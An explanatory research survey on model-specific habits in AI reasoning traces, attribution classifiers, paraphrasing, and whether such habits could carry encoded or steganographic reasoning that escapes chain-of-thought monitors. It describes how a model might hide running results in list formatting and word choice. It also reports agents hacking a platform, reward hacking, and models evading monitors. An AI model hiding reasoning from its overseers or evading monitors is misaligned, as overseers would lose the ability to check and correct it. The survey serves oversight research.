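# Model-specific habits in AI reasoning text and what they imply for encoded reasoning

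## What are reasoning traces, model fingerprints and encoded reasoning?

A *chain of thought* is the text that a large language model writes while it works towards an answer, and the text for any one question is a *reasoning trace*. Models write these traces in different styles, and a fairly simple classifier can often tell which model wrote a given one. This matters for AI safety because developers read reasoning traces to check what their models are doing, and the check is only as good as the match between what the text means to a reader and what it does for the model. A stylistic habit could in principle be a place where a model keeps information that nobody else can read, though most such habits probably have no hidden function.

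### Text that the model reads back

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The trace therefore becomes part of the input for whatever the model writes next. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two sampling steps. Given a question Q, the model first samples a chain of thought from P(CoT | Q), then samples an answer A from P(A | Q, CoT). Changing the trace may change the probabilities in the second step.

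Ordinary language models will write a chain of thought if a user asks for one. *Reasoning models* go through a stage of training aimed at it. The method, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) outlines for its own models, is reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. Over time the model learns to try different strategies and to recognise its mistakes before it answers. In the simplest version the reward depends only on the final answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that training then shapes the trace only indirectly, through its contribution to a good answer. Nobody grades how it reads. (This is also why odd uses of the text are conceivable at all. If some quirk of layout helped a model to get answers right, this kind of training would have no reason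 to remove it.)

Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, a stack of layers in which information moves upwards, and sideways from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. On easier problems, the model can finish in a single pass through the layers, so it tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't need to.

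That argument shows that hard reasoning must leave something in the text, but not that a person can understand it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give its tokens meanings very different from the usual ones, but they think current models mostly don't, because training on human writing strongly inclines them to use language as humans do.

An invented example shows what the exception would look like. Suppose a model has to work out whether the sum of a long column of numbers is even or odd, and it works through the column in batches. After the first batch, the running total is even. The model could write "even so far". Or it could make the next list in its trace bulleted for even or numbered for odd, and look back at that list when it reaches the second batch. The choice of format stores one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ten such lists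 would store ten bits, enough to tell 1,024 cases apart. Each list would look normal, and a reader who didn't know the rule would notice only slightly inconsistent formatting.

### What developers look for in the text

A *monitor* is a model or classifier that reads another model's reasoning to flag problems. Monitoring relies on the fact that models that exploit a flaw in their training rewards, or follow a malicious instruction planted on a web page, often say so in their traces. Korbak and colleagues cite phrases such as "Let's hack". The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by late 2026 it was typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and reasoning text.

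OpenAI has relied on monitoring reasoning traces more than most developers have. *An Alien Mind*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes a rule of rewarding the outcome of the reasoning while leaving the reasoning unsupervised, so that training does not directly reward concealment in the trace. OpenAI also hid the traces of its first reasoning model from users, mainly to protect them from such training pressure. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught them had it been running. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) uses that statement to show what developers would lose if traces stopped being informative.

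Traces are becoming less informative, mostly for reasons other than encoding. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Pretraining improvements and some architectural changes increase what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase its control over the reasoning it writes. The researchers therefore expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces. A model that can do without the text has no need to encode anything in it. Encoded reasoning is a separate concern, in which the model depends on the text but the reader can't tell what the model uses it for.

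### Idiosyncrasies, fingerprints and attribution

An *idiosyncrasy* is a statistical regularity in one model's text that differs from the regularities in other models' text. For example, a model that uses bullets in nine of ten lists has an idiosyncrasy if other models use them in five of ten, even though a single bulleted list can't show which model wrote it.

*Attribution* means predicting which of several candidate models wrote a text, and it can be used to measure idiosyncrasies. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave N models the same prompts and trained a classifier on the outputs to predict which model wrote texts it had not seen. If all the models drew their text from the same distribution, no classifier could beat random guessing, which is right one time in N. Higher accuracy is therefore evidence that the models' outputs differ. With five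 chat models, guessing would score 20%, and the classifier scored 97.1%.

In one variation, they replaced every word in each response with "xxx" and kept only the formatting: bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. The classifier still identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time. ChatGPT tended to put key points in bold inside its numbered lists, while Claude used plain numbers and bullets. So the way a model lays out its lists helps identify it, and this can be explained without assuming a code.

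Like those chat answers, reasoning traces are recognisable. *ReasonOps* (2026) breaks 44,662 traces from 12 models into seven recurring kinds of move. A classifier that uses these moves and some typical phrases identifies the source model with a macro-AUC of 0.987. Roughly, this means that given one trace from a particular model and one from another, the classifier rates the first as more likely to be that model's about 99 times in 100.

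A *fingerprint* is a set of idiosyncrasies sufficient to identify a model. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) calls such patterns "implicit" fingerprints. They arise without anyone planting them, unlike the marks developers can deliberately add to a model's output to recognise it later. Whether a set of habits identifies a model also depends on which other models it is being compared with. Habits that separate Claude from Gemini may be useless for telling apart two sizes of the same model.

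### Four things that are easy to confuse

A trace can mislead in several quite different ways, and researchers have not agreed on names for them. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) offers the clearest classification, with four types.

**Unfaithful reasoning** is a trace that doesn't correspond to the reasoning behind the answer. For example, a user says a sum is surely odd, and the model accepts this, then writes out an addition that arrives at "odd". The addition stores nothing that the model used to reach its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a student showing their work. An unfaithful trace is like work that the student filled in after copying the answer.

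Liu and colleagues test for this by taking the trace away. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives its answer with the trace in place, and p₀ the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to think. Their *necessity* score is

(log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀).

If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is zero, and the trace made no difference. If p₀ falls to 0.01, the score is about 0.96, and the trace made a large difference. Liu and colleagues call an in-between case internalised reasoning. Here the model needs the extra passes through its layers that it gets from writing more text, but any filler of the same length would work. A necessity score can't distinguish this from a trace whose content the model uses, so they also try swapping in a trace from an unrelated problem.

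Faithfulness is also different from usefulness to a monitor. A trace might leave out half of what drove an answer and still contain the one sentence a monitor needed. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers need separate evidence for each property.

**Steganographic messaging** hides information the model already has inside innocent-looking text. For example, someone tells the model that a sum is odd, and the model writes a holiday packing list and numbers it so that a second model that knows the rule can recover "odd". The model doesn't use the list to do any arithmetic. Likewise, in the messaging condition of the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, the prompt supplies the values and the model only has to hide them.

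**Encoded reasoning** is reasoning whose text carries steps that the model uses but that the text's ordinary meaning does not show. In its open form, the model does not disguise the encoding. For example, a trace might consist only of bullets and numerals with no words after them, each recording whether a running total is even or odd after one more batch. Any reader would notice that the trace was strange but could not tell what it meant.

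**Steganographic reasoning** is the covert form. Now the model writes a guide to Lisbon, with lists of museums and restaurants, and the style of each list records whether the running total is even or odd. To choose the next list's style, the model has to decode "even" or "odd" from the last list, add the next batch, and encode the new result, while still giving sensible travel advice. Artem Karpov, writing on the forum LessWrong, stresses that this cycle of decoding, computing and encoding distinguishes hidden reasoning from hidden messages.

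Steganographic reasoning and messaging can be hard to tell apart. A model might work out the first few running totals within its layers, copy them into the lists, and never read them back. As Schulz and colleagues note, this would look like steganographic reasoning but would actually be messaging. Karpov raises a related doubt about an early experiment by Roger and Greenblatt. In that experiment, a model worked out a fact about a person, chose one of several stock opening sentences based on the result, and later used that sentence to decide what to say. Karpov considers this storage, with the logic done elsewhere. The same objection applies to a single bulleted list that records "even". The list still counts as encoded reasoning on the broad definition because the model later uses the bit, but storing one bit is far simpler than planning something in secret.

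### The same words for different things

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Some authors use encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning interchangeably. According to Schulz and colleagues, a study by Skaf and others used "steganographic" for reasoning that was illegible but undisguised. Karpov also objects to that usage. The model in that study wrote "R" and "L", apparently for right and left, and Karpov calls this *ciphered* reasoning because the hiding was obvious and a monitor could ask the model what the letters stood for. Liu and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" for information hidden within seemingly readable text, including digits encoded in punctuation, spacing or capital letters, which is close to what others call steganography. Davies and Bearman classify steganography as a third kind of unfaithfulness and put illegible text in a separate category.

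Evidence for one of these phenomena can be mistaken for evidence of a related one. Researchers have shown that steganographic messaging and openly encoded reasoning can both emerge when training penalises a model for what a monitor sees. But Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this. OpenAI found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor, and sometimes able to evade monitors when told to, but saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

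Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for encoded reasoning by paraphrasing its traces and checking whether performance fell. It concluded that most of the information the model uses from its traces in mathematics is likely understandable to humans. It also cautioned that this doesn't mean the model always writes down the information a monitor needs.

### Three questions about any habit

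When someone notices a regularity in a model's traces, such as using bullets for its lists, the first question is whether it is **identifiable**, meaning that it helps to tell this model from others. Suppose model A uses bullets for nine lists in ten and model B for one in ten. If a list is equally likely to come from either model and it has bullets, there is a 90% chance that A wrote it.

That leaves open whether the author uses it. If A bullets its lists whatever the column adds up to, the bullets hold no information about the sum, so A can't get any from them. A model's lists can also carry information when it has no distinctive overall preference for bullets. A model that follows the even-or-odd rule, on columns where half the totals are even, will bullet half its lists. A model that picks its list style at random would use bullets just as often, but each of the rule-following model's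 lists carries a full bit about the problem.

If the author does use the regularity, whether **others can use it** too depends on who is reading. Anyone who works out the list rule can read the bit as easily as the model that wrote it. Karpov argues that a hidden code is dangerous only if the monitor can't decode it, and a monitor built from the same model, or one sharing some of its weights, might already be able to. Researchers have proposed measuring the difference between readers as a *steganographic gap*, which is how much more a text helps a model that may know the code than it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't.

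## How well can a model be identified from its reasoning text, and does rewriting hide it?

Most models have a recognisable way of reasoning in writing. In a test with twelve models, a classifier identified the right one about four times in five. It is often nearly perfect when choosing between just two unrelated models, but does much worse on models that learned from the same teacher model. Rewording ordinary answers only somewhat hides which model wrote them. Researchers do not seem to have tried this on reasoning traces, so its effect there is less clear.

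### How an attribution test works

Researchers first give every model the same problems. If one model answered chemistry questions and another wrote Python, a classifier could tell the models apart by topic without learning anything about style.

Next, they turn each text into numbers. They might choose features by hand, such as the share of sentences that begin with "wait". They might count words, usually weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that occur often in this text and less to words that occur in many texts. Or they might use a neural network to produce an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Embeddings tend to capture more than counts do, but it's harder to tell what they capture.

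The classifier for these numbers can be simple. Logistic regression, a common choice, learns a weight for each combination of feature and model, adds up the weighted features for each model, and picks the model with the highest total.

All the texts on a given problem have to go in the same set, either training or test. Suppose each model tries a geometry problem five times, and model A always solves it with coordinates. If three of A's attempts are in the training set and two are in the test set, the classifier can learn that using coordinates on this problem indicates model A, which is true but doesn't help it identify A on other problems. So researchers usually divide the problems into five groups, called folds. They train on the texts from four folds, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing.

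Besides comparing the classifier's score with random guessing, it is useful to split one model's texts into two halves at random and test whether the classifier can tell the halves apart. It should fail, and if it succeeds, something in the set-up is revealing which half each text came from.

### Twelve models and seven moves

For *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou at Stanford ran the 12 models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, and kept about 3,720 traces per model.

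They wanted to derive from the data a small vocabulary for what a model is doing at each point in a trace, so they looked at the first three words of every sentence. An opening like "let me check" counted as a *pivot* if it appeared in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks, and if all its words were among the 2,000 most common in the collection. That left 5,464 pivots. They then tried sorting the pivots into different numbers of groups based on how similar their embeddings were. Seven groups gave the best agreement with a language model that sorted unseen passages independently.

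Each group is a kind of reasoning move. A model can start something ("let me verify"), anchor itself in what it knows ("the question is"), set a constraint ("so we need"), draw an inference ("so the answer"), try a hypothesis ("alternatively perhaps"), add a qualification ("but the problem") or backtrack ("wait, no"). All twelve models make all seven moves, but in different proportions. The Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, set many constraints, while the Claude models and xAI's Grok-3-Mini anchor unusually often.

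The researchers computed 117 features of each trace's sequence of moves to predict which model wrote it. These include how common each move is in each quarter of the trace, which moves tend to follow which, and how long a run of the same move lasts. They added 8,000 TF-IDF features from the opening phrases. Their classifier, XGBoost, combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It identified the right model for 79.9% of traces, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

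This accuracy is lower than the macro-AUC of 0.987 because the AUC compares one trace with another, whereas for accuracy a trace counts as correct only if its true author scores higher than the other eleven models. A trace can score very high for its true author and slightly higher for a closely related model.

Two of the models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, learned to reason from the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The classifier assigned 41% of the Llama version's traces to the Qwen version, and 29% of the Qwen version's traces to the Llama version. Their base models come from different companies, so the obvious thing they share is the teacher. The classifier also confused Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with each other in 21% to 26% of cases. It mistook Kimi-K2.5 for Kimi-K2 in 10% of cases, and Kimi-K2 for Kimi-K2.5 in 5%. Mistakes outside these groups were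 rare.

Each model may have a distinctive pattern of moves, but the classifier could be relying largely on the phrase features, and *ReasonOps* gives no identification score for the moves alone. The Qwen models are a reason to suspect this, because the classifier seldom confuses them even though they use the seven moves in almost identical proportions. They must therefore differ in their wording or in the order of their moves.

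The same features also help predict whether an answer is right. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, a classifier ranked the correct one higher about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. A small neural network did equally well from the labels of the moves alone, and it reached 66% from the first half of the trace. The models did little better than chance, at 51%, when asked to judge their own reasoning.

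So the moves carry information about the answer that an outside program can extract, though the model that wrote the text may also use it. What a move indicates also depends on how hard the problem is. On easy problems, correct traces had far more forward-moving moves than hesitant ones, and the size of that gap was a good predictor of success. On hard problems, the gap did not predict success at all.

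The Claude traces may be summaries rather than raw reasoning. *ReasonOps* describes all its traces as raw, but Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped returning plain reasoning to developers who use their models, and that the readable part is either missing or heavily summarised. If this was already true of the two Claude models when the Stanford team queried them, the classifier learned the style of Claude's summaries, which might be part of why it mixed up the two models. The study's other closed model, Grok-3-Mini, is not made by any of these three companies. The remaining nine models have open weights, and the confusion between R1's students doesn't depend on the Claude traces.

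### Other ways of telling traces apart

The move-based classifier can use the length of each trace, which differs a lot between models. In an appendix, Panfilov and colleagues describe a cruder classifier that can't use length. It counts every string of three to five characters in a trace, then scales the counts so that their overall size is the same for long and short traces. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression for each pair of models and kept all traces for the same problem in the same cross-validation fold.

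On 90 problems, they compared traces from six open models with reference traces from other models. Every AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Splitting a single model's traces in half gave 0.45 to 0.53, close to chance as expected. Related models were again somewhat harder to separate. Against Kimi-K2.5, its successor Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.94, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and another open model, Inkling, scored at least 0.98. So a classifier can separate models very well without using trace length or any information about reasoning moves.

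Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, built a method that describes in words how models' traces differ, which scores like these don't show. A language model compares two models' traces on the same question and lists distinguishing features. It then marks which of those features occur in other traces, and a logistic regression uses the marks to predict which model wrote each trace. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the language model looks at the misclassified pair and proposes more features. The researchers gave the models neutral code names such as "Omelet", because a real name often reveals a model's size or speciality.

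With 24,444 traces from 12 open models, this method was 80% to 100% accurate on pairs of models that differed substantially in size, base model or speciality. It told the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest with 80% to 93% accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and did worse as the sizes got closer. On the harder benchmarks, the classifier needed data on how often each feature appeared in a trace, not just whether it appeared. This agrees with *ReasonOps*. The models seem to share most of their habits and differ in how often they use each one.

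Some of the features are quite specific. Seed-Coder, which learned to reason on programming tasks, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning on 2%, and those problems all already contained code. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus kept checking that its answer was in the requested format, long after it had found the answer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training, in which a correct answer earns a reward only if an automatic checker can extract it.

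Other features reflect competence. The smaller Qwen3 models often reasoned in circles or kept switching between theories. The researchers had these models summarise their own traces, add or remove steps to match the habits of correct reasoning, and expand the result back into a full trace. This improved accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 3.3% to 5.7% in three of the four model sizes tested. The word "style" is therefore a bit misleading, because part of what identifies a model is how well it reasons. That part could presumably also help another model that reads the trace.

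### What gives away an ordinary answer

Researchers have analyzed what makes up a model's fingerprint more thoroughly in ordinary answers than in reasoning traces. Most of this work builds on Sun and colleagues, who trained their classifier for the five chat models on 10,000 answers from each. Accuracy in telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 was only 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

They then altered the text in stages. Removing punctuation and formatting lowered accuracy on the five chat models only from 97.1% to 95.1%. Putting the remaining words in random order lowered it to 88.9%, and shuffling the letters lowered it to 39.1%. So models are identifiable mostly by which words they use and how often. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", and Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Accuracy was around 50% even with only the first token of an answer.

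Length and formatting could have explained much of this accuracy, so the researchers tested instructions that restricted each one on four mid-sized open models. Accuracy on these models was 96.3% without the instructions. It fell to 93.0% when the researchers asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. The models followed both instructions but remained easy to recognise.

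Sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each token, are another possible confound. Developers recommend different settings for different models, and Chen and colleagues ran each model on its recommended ones. Sun and colleagues tested whether they could tell which settings had produced each of one model's answers. Their best accuracy for any pair of settings was 59.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Such a small effect is unlikely to account for the accuracies of 80% to 100% that Chen and colleagues found.

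### What survives rewriting

To find out how much of the fingerprint depended on wording, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese, or summarise each in one paragraph. They then trained new classifiers on the rewritten answers. This made the test stricter, since a classifier trained on the originals could fail on the rewritten answers just because they looked unfamiliar, even if they still contained enough information to identify the model.

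Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They gave 799 open-ended prompts to eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, each from a different family. Their main classifier combined four groups of features: layout and length, grammar and vocabulary statistics, words and character strings, and embeddings. They kept all answers to the same prompt in the same fold. Besides paraphrasing the answers, they tried stripping them by cutting up to 15 words from each end and removing formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emojis.

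| Text given to the classifier | Sun and colleagues: five models, chance 20% | Modarres and colleagues: eight models, chance 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 81.4% |
| Paraphrased in full | 91.4% | 71.9% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | – |
| Stripped | – | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped | – | 55.9% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | – |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the models, prompts, classifiers and amounts of training data differ. But in both experiments, a full paraphrase lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and accuracy stayed well above chance even after the harshest treatment.

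In the second experiment, paraphrasing reduced accuracy less than stripping did, partly because of the paraphraser's instructions. Modarres and colleagues told it to preserve the meaning, every fact and example, the tone, the approximate length, and the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists. Following these instructions required little change to the layout. With layout and length features alone, accuracy was 52.4% on the originals and 48.1% on the paraphrases, but only 23.1% once the paraphrases had also lost their formatting and punctuation. The even-or-odd code described earlier, in which a model chooses between bulleted and numbered lists, might well survive this kind of paraphrasing, which matters if paraphrasing is to be used as a defence.

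Layout explains only part of this, because a classifier that used only words and character strings still identified the source of 53.9% of the answers after both treatments. Some of the original vocabulary probably remains, since a paraphraser can't replace every word. Models also differ in what they include, and a faithful paraphrase keeps that content. In descriptions of these differences that Sun and colleagues generated with a language model, ChatGPT gave more background and detail, while Claude kept to the essentials. A one-paragraph summary removes much of this detail, which would explain why summarising hid the source model so much better than paraphrasing did.

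A model is also harder to identify when the task gives it less freedom over what to write. Trained on other sets of prompts and tested on the original texts, the classifier of Modarres and colleagues identified the model behind 95.3% of answers that argued a case or gave advice. It identified only 35.9% of answers that rewrote a given passage and 39.4% of those that combined a few supplied notes. Accuracy was also lower on shorter texts. With 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text, it was between 22% and 27%, about half of what the classifier achieved with whole answers.

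These rewriting results all concern ordinary answers, and it is unclear how they carry over to reasoning. Traces often run to thousands of words, which should help a classifier, but a mathematics problem may restrict the content more than a request for advice does. *ReasonOps*, Chen and colleagues and Panfilov and colleagues all compare different models' traces, but none of them tests whether paraphrasing would hide which model wrote a trace, and no other study seems to have tested this.

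Paraphrasing might change a model's wording without changing its reasoning moves, such as backtracking. If a paraphraser changed "wait, no" to "actually, that's wrong", the model would still be backtracking at the same point. So paraphrasing should do little to hide which model wrote the text if the moves identify it, but could do a lot if the opening phrases do. It would be fairly easy to test this by paraphrasing the existing traces and training one classifier on the moves and another on the phrases.

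The Claude traces in *ReasonOps* can't replace this experiment, even if they are summaries. Only Claude's traces would have gone through a summariser, so the summariser's style would distinguish them from the other models' traces. In the experiments on answers, the same model rewrote every model's text.

### Habits that students learn from teachers

A model trained on another model's output can pick up the habits that identify that other model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, where guessing would get 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama's chat version and the other on answers from Gemma's. A classifier separated the two copies with 98.9% accuracy.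 In these experiments, a model's style depended much more on its fine-tuning text than on its base model.

The confusion between R1's two students looks like the same effect in reasoning traces. Work on detecting distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher's output, also suggests that much of the evidence for who the teacher was is in the reasoning text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to pick a student's teacher from a list of candidates. For seven publicly released students of DeepSeek-R1, R1's reasoning traces were critical. With only R1's final answers, the method never picked R1, although random guessing would have been right 10% of the time. All seven students have the same teacher, so a method that consistently prefers some wrong candidate scores zero. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that different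 models give to each step of a student's reasoning, and finds that this can identify the true teacher "to some extent".

However, a student doesn't become a perfect copy of its teacher. Modarres and colleagues tried to distinguish three students from their teachers by their ordinary answers, and succeeded 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. The Mistral result suggests that related models don't always write alike. The other two results are compatible with a strong similarity between student and teacher, because a classifier choosing between only two models may be able to separate them even if they are more like each other than like any third model.

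### When the author is not on the list

Nearly all of these tests are *closed-set*, meaning that the true author is always one of the candidates. If the true author is missing, the classifier still picks one of them. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on five models, left out Grok, and then gave it Grok's answers. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. This showed only that ChatGPT was the closest match among the candidates, but someone who saw only the output might conclude that ChatGPT had written the text.

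Attribution methods that do well on known authors can do very badly on new ones. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write whole books, averaging 49,000 words. They cut 1,500 tokens from the start and end of each book to remove titles and other standard matter that could identify the author. When they tested existing methods on a model missing from the training data, performance dropped by as much as 70%, even with plenty of training books from the other models.

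A model that is easy to recognise can still be hard to flag as unknown if the classifier wasn't trained on it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified models browsing the web from their clicks, scrolling and timing, without any text. The most recognisable model on one benchmark, Seed-2.0-Lite, had an F1 score of 96.1%, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. When the researchers left that model out of training and tested whether the classifier could tell that its sessions came from an unknown model, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

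Their experiment also exposed a confound that could affect reasoning traces. A classifier trained with one *harness*, the software that connects an agent's model to the browser, fell to near chance with another, so it had learned to recognise a combination of model and harness. Reasoning traces could similarly depend on the prompt template, the thinking budget and the provider's serving software. In *ReasonOps*, Grok-3-Mini ran with its reasoning effort set to high, the Claude and Qwen3 models had token budgets, and most of the others used default settings. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise the effects of these settings.

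Such choices probably don't explain everything. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, and it still got between 67.9% and 84.2% right, depending on which set they held back. They also fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on mathematics problems, then applied the resulting weight change at seven strengths, keeping the prompts and all other settings the same. The stronger the change, the more easily a classifier could tell the altered model from the original. Neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the classifier mostly scored close to chance.

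## Does a peculiar style show that something is hidden?

A peculiar style doesn't by itself show that something is hidden, because a model can have a very recognisable style that stores nothing about the problem. A model can also store a lot about the problem in text that looks like any other model's. The difficult cases are traces so strange that people can't follow them, such as some from OpenAI's o3. Most of this strangeness seems to come from words drifting in meaning and leftovers from training. The tests so far don't exclude a hidden code, but they give little reason to suspect one.

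### Why a fingerprint is not a code

With a fingerprint, the text depends on which model wrote it. With encoded reasoning, it depends on a hidden intermediate result that the author later uses. Let M be the model, Q the question, T the text, O the ordinary meaning of the text, and S the intermediate result. *Mutual information*, written I, is the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. There is a fingerprint if

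I(M; T | Q) > 0,

where the vertical bar means "given". Encoding needs

I(S; T | M, O) > 0,

so the text has to reveal something about S to a reader who already knows the author and has understood the ordinary meaning. It also needs a causal link. If someone altered the part of the text that carries S, the author's later steps would have to change.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus shows that a model can have a distinctive habit that doesn't encode hidden reasoning. Much of its habitual format-checking comes after it has found the answer, so that checking can't store a step toward the answer. Conversely, if twelve models all learned the even-or-odd list rule from the same training data, every trace would hide a running total, but the rule wouldn't help identify which of the twelve wrote a given trace.

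The amounts of information are also very different. If a trace comes from one of 12 equally likely models, the author's identity is worth log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. No trace can reveal more than that about who wrote it, however long it is. (By a standard inequality, a classifier that is right 79.9% of the time, like the one in *ReasonOps*, must extract at least 2.2 of those bits.)

Suppose a model adds up a column of numbers in 24 batches and records after each one whether the running total is even or odd. If odd and even batches are equally likely, the record has 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible values and takes 24 bits. Each new column needs another 24, so the hidden record could reach 2,400 bits over 100 columns, while the author's identity would still take only 3.6. The 24 bits are a maximum, since a model might work through several batches within its layers and write down only some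 of the totals.

A habit that is the same on every problem can't encode reasoning about a particular one. Identifying which model wrote a text mostly relies on habits like this, so high accuracy at it is weak evidence of encoded reasoning.

A reasoning trace has enough room for a code. One commenter on 1a3orn's LessWrong post *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) gave the example of a model that can call its plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. Choosing among eight words can store three bits, so eight such choices could store 24 bits. 1a3orn replied that these words already mean different things, since a plan can be reasonable without being robust. A model with something to record would probably use those existing meanings rather than a code. This argument is about what training is likely to produce, and it seems right to me only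 for models that nobody has pushed towards concealment.

*ReasonOps* found that a model's habits vary with the difficulty of the problem and with whether the answer is right, so they carry some information about both. But information that an outside classifier can read isn't hidden, whether or not the model also uses it.

### The vocabulary of o3

The best-known strange traces come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Schoen and colleagues (2025) published excerpts in a study of scheming. One contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane, and then returns to the task.

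o3 uses these words far more often than people do. When solving science puzzles, it used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary human text does, and in tests of its alignment 6,943 times as often, according to figures 1a3orn reproduces from the study. Differences this large make the words a very clear sign of which model wrote the text. 1a3orn finds it hard to see how such passages could amount to thought, but their appearance can't settle that. The eight words quoted above come from a set of five, so they could store up to 18 bits if the model chose each one freely.

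Other words in o3's traces look normal but have acquired unusual meanings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, examined part of o3's capability training, before any safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more of those uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be grading or checking its work. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for various things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. The name appeared more often than "OpenAI" in five test environments.

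This second group matters more for monitoring. "Watchers" carries meaning in the reasoning, and a monitor that searched for "grader" would miss it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot such terms, whereas "illusions" and "overshadows" stand out immediately. But they worked out roughly what the terms meant by reading them in context, so the words are jargon that outsiders can learn rather than a code that only o3 can read.

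### Does the illegible text help?

If illegible passages store steps that a model needs, removing those passages should lower its performance. Jose (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. According to Sullivan and Koller (2026) in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, several frontier models wrote apparent nonsense within otherwise valid traces, and performance fell considerably when Jose removed it.

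Such a fall could have several causes. The passages might contain information the model needs, or they might only give it extra passes through its layers. The edited trace might also be unlike anything the model would normally write, which could harm its performance whatever purpose the missing words served. Jose acknowledged this last problem in a comment on 1a3orn's post.

Jose also checked whether more legible traces were more often correct. Across 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with correctness, although on many individual questions legible traces were correct more often or less often than illegible ones. The pattern might have been clearer if the model needed a code for hard steps, but it might also have been clearer if the illegible text were gibberish that interfered with its reasoning.

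The study's results for DeepSeek-R1 have a more basic problem. Jose gave R1 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, without the multiple-choice options, and collected three traces for each. GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility. R1 is an open model that various companies host, and Jose's requests went to the provider Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another provider, Novita, and described the outcome in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*.

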